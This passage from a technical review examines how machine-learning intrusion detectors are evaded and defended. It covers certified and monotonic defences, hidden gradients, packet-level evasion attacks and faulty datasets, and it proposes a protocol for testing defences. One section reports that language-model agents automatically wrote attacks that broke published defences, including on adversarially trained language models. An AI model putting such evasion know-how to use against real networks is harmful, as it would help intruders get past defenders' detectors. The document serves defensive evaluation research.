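A flag in a flow record is either 0 or 1, so flipping one moves the record by a distance of 1. With noise of 0.25 and 200 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.46, so no certificate covers even one flipped flag. Li treats the certificate as conservative because a flip is larger than the radius. That is true only if the attacker stays within the radius, which a real attacker doesn't have to do.

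Numerical features can have the same problem. For HOIC floods, the general version of BARS gave a mean radius of 0.052 for the initial window size, which is the amount of data a machine announces it can receive when it opens a connection. If this feature ranges from 0 to 65,535 bytes, the radius covers a change of about 3,400 bytes. But the sender can announce any value in that range, and the flood may work just as well.

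Inserted packets can change many columns at once. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) reports that a packet-level attack remained highly successful against BARS because its changes exceeded the certified region. This does not invalidate the proof, which covers only changes within that region. On some datasets the attack succeeded more often with BARS than without it, probably because the noise had made the detector less accurate.

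A better certificate would measure changes in the units an attacker works with, such as bytes of padding, seconds of delay and extra packets. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents such a method. It makes the copies for the vote by applying the same kinds of change as an attacker, including inserting packets. The paper reports much stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six traffic classifiers and two datasets. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of certifying inputs that mix continuous and discrete values.

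These methods fit network traffic much better than a distance between scaled rows does. The defender still has to choose limits that cover the changes an attacker can make, because a certificate for up to five extra packets is of little use if the attacker can send fifty.

### Monotonic models

Some models need no limit on how much an attacker adds. A model is monotonic if increasing any feature can never lower its malicious score:

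$$x'_i \ge x_i \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x') \ge f(x).$$

Here $f$ is the score, not the label. A designer can guarantee this in a neural network by keeping every weight at zero or above and using units whose output never falls as their input rises. If a malicious input is already above the alarm threshold, adding content can't bring it below. The guarantee requires no noisy copies, and it again holds whichever model the attacker used to choose the addition.

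Monotonic detectors suit malware detection, where an attacker can often add harmless material to a program but can't remove the parts that do the damage. They suit flow records less well. If a monotonic detector that uses only packet and byte counts flags a password-guessing flow with 20 packets and 3,000 bytes, it must also flag every flow with at least as many of both, including most ordinary downloads. Averages cause a different problem, because adding small packets lowers the average packet size.

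Monotonic models are better suited to counts that are more suspicious the higher they are, such as failed logins or the number of different ports one address has tried in the past hour. Extra traffic can't reduce those counts, though an attacker can keep them low by slowing down or using more addresses. A designer could combine such counts with ordinary features, but the guarantee would then hold only for added traffic that leaves the ordinary features unchanged.

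## Would the published results hold against an informed attacker on a working network?

Apart from certificates, the evidence for the defences described so far comes from tests in which researchers chose the attack, the traffic and how to count the results. An informed attacker would study the defence before choosing an attack, and would have to send real packets. A working network also carries different traffic from the public datasets. Each of these differences could change the published figures considerably.

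### Defences that hide their gradients

Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the decision boundary more secure. Suppose a detector rounds each of three features to the nearest 0.1, applies the weights (1, 2, 0) and labels a flow malicious if the score is above zero. A malicious flow with all three features at 0.3 scores 0.9. A tiny change to any feature leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero, FGSM does nothing and the measured attack success rate is 0%.

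Now suppose an attacker trains an ordinary surrogate, with no rounding step, and gets the weights (2, 1, 0). With a budget of 0.4, FGSM on the surrogate lowers the first two features to −0.1. The rounding detector scores the altered flow at −0.3 and misses it. A white-box attacker could have sent the same flow, so the direct attack failed only because it did not find it. If the transferred attack had also failed, that would have been little evidence of robustness, because the surrogate may simply have been poor.

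Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which image defences hide gradients. Rounding and similar steps leave the gradient missing or wrong. Random choices during classification change it from one run to the next. Very long computations, such as running a purifier for many steps, can make it vanish or explode. They got round the first problem by using a smooth approximation of the step when computing the gradient, the second by averaging over many random draws, and the third by rewriting the problem to avoid the long computation. Defences for intrusion detectors use some of the same methods. Hashemi and Keller's autoencoder draws random masks, and Merzouk and colleagues' purifier runs a network dozens of times.

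Athalye and colleagues then attacked nine defences that claimed robustness to white-box attacks, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Taken on their own, six of these fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy under the new attacks, and the seventh fell to 55%. Adversarial training with PGD showed no sign of hidden gradients and kept 47% accuracy on a standard image dataset.

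They also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate;
- an attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs.

The first sign appeared in Nasir and colleagues' results, where PGD did less damage than FGSM, probably because its steps were too small. A warning sign is therefore a reason to fix the attack before blaming the defence. The last sign needs careful interpretation with network traffic, because an attack that may change only 22 of 65 features can fail at any budget if the detector can identify the flow as malicious from the other 43.

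Hidden gradients remained a problem after 2018. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews later work on testing defences and cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, the training method with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, can hide gradients under some settings of batch size, learning rate and $\beta$. It reports that in 2020 Croce and Hein ran a standard bundle of four attacks on more than 50 defended image models, and that all but one were less robust than published, often by more than ten percentage points. The review also mentions bugs that researchers found in three established programs for verifying neural networks, so even a proof depends on correct software.

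### Can AI agents do the testing?

Designing an attack around each defence takes expert time, which is one reason many studies skip it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do the work. An agent receives the paper describing an image defence, along with its code, and must write a program that produces adversarial examples against the defence. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a training course.

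In the version published at a conference later in 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences but only 37% of the real ones. Among single models, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. Agents have improved a great deal since these models came out, so current ones could probably break more.

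More recent evidence comes from language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly wrote, tested and revised attack algorithms without human help. They developed the best one on unrelated models, yet it misled an adversarially trained model every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier automated method. The paper argues that this kind of automated search should be the minimum test for any new defence. Months earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had observed that human experts routinely beat automated attacks on language models, so for now a thorough test should probably include both human and automated attacks.

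Intrusion detectors should be easier for an agent to test than image classifiers in one respect, because the models are small and quick to attack. But automated testing needs a program that can check whether an attack worked. For images, the program only has to measure the size of the change and read the model's label, while for traffic it also has to establish that somebody could send the altered packets and that they would still do harm, which may require a test network.

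Getting old defences to run is another obstacle. Carlini and colleagues identified 211 papers with public code for a range of image defences, but could reproduce only 46. Most of the rest still failed after a few hours of work, often because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Researchers who want others to test an intrusion-detection defence could help by releasing code that still runs.

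### How many traffic defences faced an informed attacker?

The table sorts thirteen of the defences described earlier by what the attacker worked on. It leaves out certified defences, which don't need an adaptive test for alterations within their limits.

| What the attacker worked on | Defences |
|---|---|
| Another model, or the detector without its defence | Alatawi's adversarial training, majority vote and trained ensemble; Merzouk and colleagues' purifier; Debicha and colleagues' "adversarial" label and their later check, *TAD* |
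| The detector's answers, with no attempt to avoid the defence | Zhang and colleagues' query detection |
| The defended detector, using standard attacks | Zhang and colleagues' retrained detectors and strict vote; Nasir and colleagues' layer-wise training; McCarthy's column removal |
| The whole system, with knowledge of how the defence works | Hashemi and Keller's autoencoder; Olukola and Rahimi's AMDS |

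Six of the thirteen therefore faced attacks aimed at the defended detector, and two of those six faced an attacker who knew the whole design. Both of these tests were limited. The adaptive attacks on AMDS hardly misled even a plain vote with no defence, and part of the autoencoder's resistance came from random masks, which an attacker can average over.

Strong standard attacks may be enough to test adversarial training and column removal, because the defended detector is still a single model with no extra step to work around. Purifiers and suspicion checks add such a step, so they most need an adaptive test. Of the examples in the table, only AMDS had one. The published figures for purification and rejection are therefore the most likely to fall when someone attacks the complete system.

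### Editing features is not sending packets

Let $z$ be the packets of a malicious flow, $\phi$ the program that turns packets into a row of features, and $T$ a change to the packets. A realisable attack needs

$$f\big(\phi(T(z))\big)=\text{benign},\qquad T\in A,$$

where $A$ contains only changes that the attacker can make and that leave the attack working. A feature-space attack ignores $z$ and looks for a row $\phi(z)+\delta$ with $\delta$ inside the budget. Some rows inside the budget don't correspond to any working attack, and some working attacks produce rows far outside it.

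Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, give an example of the first problem. Slowloris is an attack that ties up a web server by keeping many connections open. Suppose its packets arrive 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. An attack on the feature row might produce any of these edits:

| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result on a network |
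|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | The attack still works |
| 18 s | 32 s | The server closes the connection before the late packet arrives |
| 26 s | 24 s | Impossible, because the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

All three rows might mislead a detector, and a feature-space test would count them all as evasions, but only the first matters to a defender. The consistency checks that Zhang and colleagues used would reject the third row but could accept the second, since 18 and 32 are both within 20% of the original values. No general rule about flow records can catch the error in the second row, because it depends on the server's configuration.

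The opposite problem arises when an attacker adds packets. Ten packets sent 0.1 seconds apart make a flow lasting 0.9 seconds. Sending one more packet 5 seconds later raises the longest gap from 0.1 to 5 seconds and the duration to 5.9 seconds. A test that limits each feature to a 20% change would exclude this altered flow, even though an attacker could easily produce it. Feature-space results can therefore be too pessimistic about some alterations and too optimistic about others, so adding a fixed margin afterwards can't correct them.

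### What attacks with real packets achieve

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* reports the highest success rates. Its attack, NetMasquerade, changes the timing and size of packets and adds a few more so that a malicious flow resembles ordinary traffic. It needs only a sign of whether traffic got through, not the detector's parameters, features or training data. The researchers sent the altered packets from a machine on a testbed and tried twelve kinds of attack against six detectors. On average, 96.65% of the malicious flows passed, with rates from 91.8% for Kitsune to 98.8% for Whisper.

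In a control experiment, randomly changing the timing of the same number of packets got only 11% to 22% of flows through, depending on the detector. Ordinary misses and general brittleness therefore can't explain most of NetMasquerade's success.

The figures leave some doubt about how well a detector would do in use. The researchers set each detector's threshold to give the best F1 score on validation data, so the false-alarm rate differs between detectors. They confirmed that two kinds of flood kept almost the same sending rate after alteration, but whether a disguised intrusion still does its job is harder to measure. In the botnet tests, some of the detectors' benign training traffic came from the same internet link as the attacker's benign examples, although the two were collected two months apart. An attacker studying someone else's private network would have a less accurate model of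 its normal traffic.

The attack also depends on feedback. The researchers assumed a detector that sits in the path of the traffic and drops whatever it labels malicious, so the attacker can infer a block from a missing reply. Against one detector, the attack reached about 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes and 89% after 1,000. Zhang and colleagues' query detection might interrupt the learning early, unless the attacker spread the probes over a botnet. A detector that never blocks would give less feedback, but it would also let the attack through until someone responded.

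*NetGuise* measures how much less often an attack succeeds when it has to run on live traffic. The attack targets censorship classifiers, which identify the application behind a connection from its first 30 packets, and tries to make one application look like another chosen one. The sender controls both ends of a tunnel and can pad or delay packets. When the sender could see all 30 packets before altering any, the attack succeeded 82.0% of the time on one dataset and 81.8% on another. When the sender had to finalise each packet before seeing the next, as on a live connection, the success rates fell to 33.2% and 5.6%.

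An attacker trying to evade an intrusion detector has an easier goal, because any kind of benign traffic will do. When *NetGuise* counted any wrong label as a success, the live rates were 56.3% and 41.9%, and the rate for evasion could well lie between these rates and the earlier ones. Attackers who write their own tools also know most of what they will send, so their success rate may fall less when they work live. But many evaluations alter a recorded flow with all its later packets visible, and *NetGuise* shows that this can overstate success many times over.

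*NetGuise* also tested defences against the version of the attack with access to all 30 packets. Retraining the classifier on altered traffic cut the attack's success rate from 82.4% to 62.8% after one round and 43.5% after four, even though the attacker also retrained each time. Having the classifier read 100 packets instead of 30 worked better, cutting the success rate to 26.1% while keeping accuracy on unaltered traffic high. But in that test the attack still altered only the first 30 packets. An informed attacker would alter the later ones too, so the 26.1% figure mostly shows how well the defence works before attackers learn of it.

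Graph-based detectors treat machines as points and connections as lines between them, and flag connections that don't fit the usual pattern. They may resist padding and delays, which do little to change which machines connect to each other. But Zhao and Hassan (2026) found in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that an attacker can hide a suspicious connection by adding harmless-looking ones around it.

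The researchers tested three detectors on four datasets and tried to hide only the malicious connections that a detector had already flagged. In four of the twelve combinations, the detector had flagged none, so there was nothing to hide. Adding two connections hid every flagged one in three of the other eight combinations, and raising that to twenty hid them all in six. On one dataset, none of the 145 connections flagged by one detector escaped, even with 50 additions.

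An attacker can easily make a few extra connections from a machine they already control, but Zhao and Hassan needed full access to the detector's gradients to choose the right ones. They therefore describe their figures as an upper bound on how easy evasion can be. An attacker without that access would need a surrogate model. Zhao and Hassan also could not run the attack on two other detectors, because the published code offers no suitable gradient path, and they rightly do not treat this as evidence that those detectors are robust.

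These three studies disagree less than their success rates make it seem. Attacks succeeded most often where the attacker had gradients, knew the whole flow in advance or could learn from thousands of replies, and much less often where *NetGuise* removed that knowledge. The lesson for defenders is to work out which of these advantages an outsider could get on their particular network.

### Do real attackers do any of this?

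Apruzzese and colleagues put the sceptical view in the title of a 2022 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file classifier with Google's permission, accept much of this view. In 2025 they wrote that there are very few known cases of real adversaries causing harm with gradient attacks on deployed systems. They say the usual explanation is that such an attack is rarely the easiest way to reach the goal. For example, an attacker can fool an image classifier by trying random variations until one works, or by changing the brightness.

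The same reasoning applies to networks. An intruder with a stolen password may produce traffic that looks normal without alteration. An attacker whose tool already gets past a detector one time in twenty may prefer to run it again. Attackers who do disguise their traffic might copy the timing of a popular application by hand.

The small number of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, though. When evasion succeeds, the detector logs the traffic as benign. If staff discover the intrusion later, they may be unable to tell whether the attacker planned the evasion with a surrogate model, adjusted the traffic by hand or got lucky.

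The slogan is also about gradients, but a defender needs to know about altered traffic however the attacker devised it. NetMasquerade never uses the target's gradients, yet its guided changes succeeded far more often than random ones, which shows that extra effort can help an attacker. The attack took about 75 hours of advance training on public traffic, then typically about an hour of learning from the target. That is little time for a group that wants to stay inside one company for months, though it is a lot for someone scanning the internet for easy victims.

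Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as a case where a gradient attack was the easiest route, because an exact copy of the model was public and the attacker lost nothing by changing a few bytes. Whether the published results hold therefore depends on the target, and attackers gain most from this kind of preparation when the detector is public or widely sold. Attacks also take less skill now that agents can write the code. Few cases had been documented as of 2025, which is a good reason to fix simpler weaknesses first, but it would be risky to assume that the number will stay low.

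### Faults in the data

Even a test that uses a strong, realisable attack can give misleading results if the dataset is faulty. Researchers have documented problems with the labels and construction of widely used intrusion datasets. Zhao and Hassan therefore used a version of CIC-IDS2017 with corrected labels. Most of the studies described earlier that used this dataset give no sign of having done the same.

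Wrong labels can make a detector look less robust than it is. Suppose a test set has 1,000 flows labelled malicious, but 200 of them are harmless. This could happen if the program that builds flows ended some attack flows too early and recorded the leftover packets as separate flows. The detector catches all 800 real attacks and labels the 200 harmless flows benign. Adversarial changes then let 80 of the real attacks evade detection. Counting the 200 harmless flows as evasions gives an apparent attack success rate of 280 out of 1,000, or 28%, while the true rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%.

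Counting only flows that the detector caught before alteration removes this error, unless the detector learned from the same wrong labels and flags the 200 harmless flows too. If slight changes then lead it to classify 150 of them as benign, the evasion rate becomes 230 out of 1,000, or 23%, and most of the counted evasions involve traffic that was never dangerous.

Other faults make a detector look more robust than it is. A detector may learn to recognise the machines behind the attacks, as Raj and colleagues' forest may have done. If the test lets the attacker change only packet timing, the detector will still catch every attack, but a real attacker using a different machine would get through without altering anything. Removing columns can also make a detector look too robust if it takes away the timing columns and leaves the ones that identify the machines.

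Near-duplicate flows can also make a detector look more robust than it is. Many of the flows that a single flooding tool produced in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are probably very similar. If researchers split such a dataset at random, the test set will contain near-duplicates of flows in the training set, and a detector can do well by memorizing the training flows. A slightly altered flow may still be closer to those flows than to anything benign, so the detector still catches it. Traffic from the next version of the tool would have no near-duplicates in the training data. Splitting by time, as Zhao and Hassan did, makes the test closer to real use, though it can't help if all the traffic from one tool falls on the same afternoon.

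The mixture of traffic can also distort results. In one of Zhao and Hassan's datasets, 97.6% of the test traffic is malicious, which raises every detector's precision. How the data is prepared matters as much. When Zhao and Hassan gave each detector the same prepared input instead of its own, one detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision over all thresholds) rose from 0.002 to 0.620 on the same underlying logs, and another's fell from 0.875 to 0.605. Robustness studies prepare their data in equally varied ways, so a difference of a few percentage points between two papers is almost no evidence of which defence is better.

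Researchers can also make a detector look more effective than it is by how they choose its threshold. With a threshold set using the labelled test data, one graph-based detector flagged at least one event in 59.6% of the attack campaigns in one dataset. When Zhao and Hassan set the threshold using earlier traffic, as a defender would have to, that share fell to zero.

### A protocol for testing a defence

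A test that avoids most of these problems would have six parts:

1. **Held-out source architectures.** Include the test described earlier, with surrogates trained on separate traffic.
2. **Held-out attack methods.** Leave at least one family of attack out of training. Report each attack separately, along with the share of flows that at least one attack hid. In Talluri's tests on leading image models, average and worst-case robustness differed by 23.5 percentage points.
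3. **An adaptive attack.** Give the attacker the complete defended system except for its secret keys and random draws, and check for the signs of hidden gradients. Include an undefended detector as a control.
4. **Realisable traffic.** Alter packets, send them across a test network, recompute the features and confirm that the attack still works. State whether the attacker could see later packets or learn from replies.
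5. **Only flows caught before alteration.** Leave out malicious flows that the detector missed anyway, and report how many there were.
6. **A fixed false-alarm rate.** Set the threshold on earlier benign traffic and compare every detector at the same rate.

The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Zhao and Hassan built a simple detector without a neural network that had the best average precision on two of their four datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 94% of malicious events on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 but only 9% on a university network and none on a third dataset. At 0.1%, it caught at most 34% on any dataset. Robustness adds little to a detector that catches so few malicious events at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

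Measuring a low false alarm rate also takes a lot of benign traffic. At a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 benign flows would produce ten false alarms on average, but chance could easily give anything from four to sixteen. A million flows would give roughly 940 to 1,060, within about 6% of the expected 1,000, provided the flows are reasonably independent.

Parts 5 and 6 work only if the results include the number of flows caught before alteration. Suppose three detectors face the same 10,000 malicious flows, all at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

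| Detector | Caught unaltered | Then hidden by the attack | Still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 9,000 | 3,600 (40%) | 5,400 |
| Defence A | 8,000 | 1,200 (15%) | 6,800 |
| Defence B | 3,000 | 0 (0%) | 3,000 |

Defence B has an attack success rate of zero because it catches only the most obvious attacks, which no alteration can hide. Defence A is the best choice if attackers disguise all their traffic. It catches 1,400 more disguised flows than the undefended detector but 1,000 fewer undisguised ones, so it catches more malicious flows overall only if attackers disguise more than about 42% of them.
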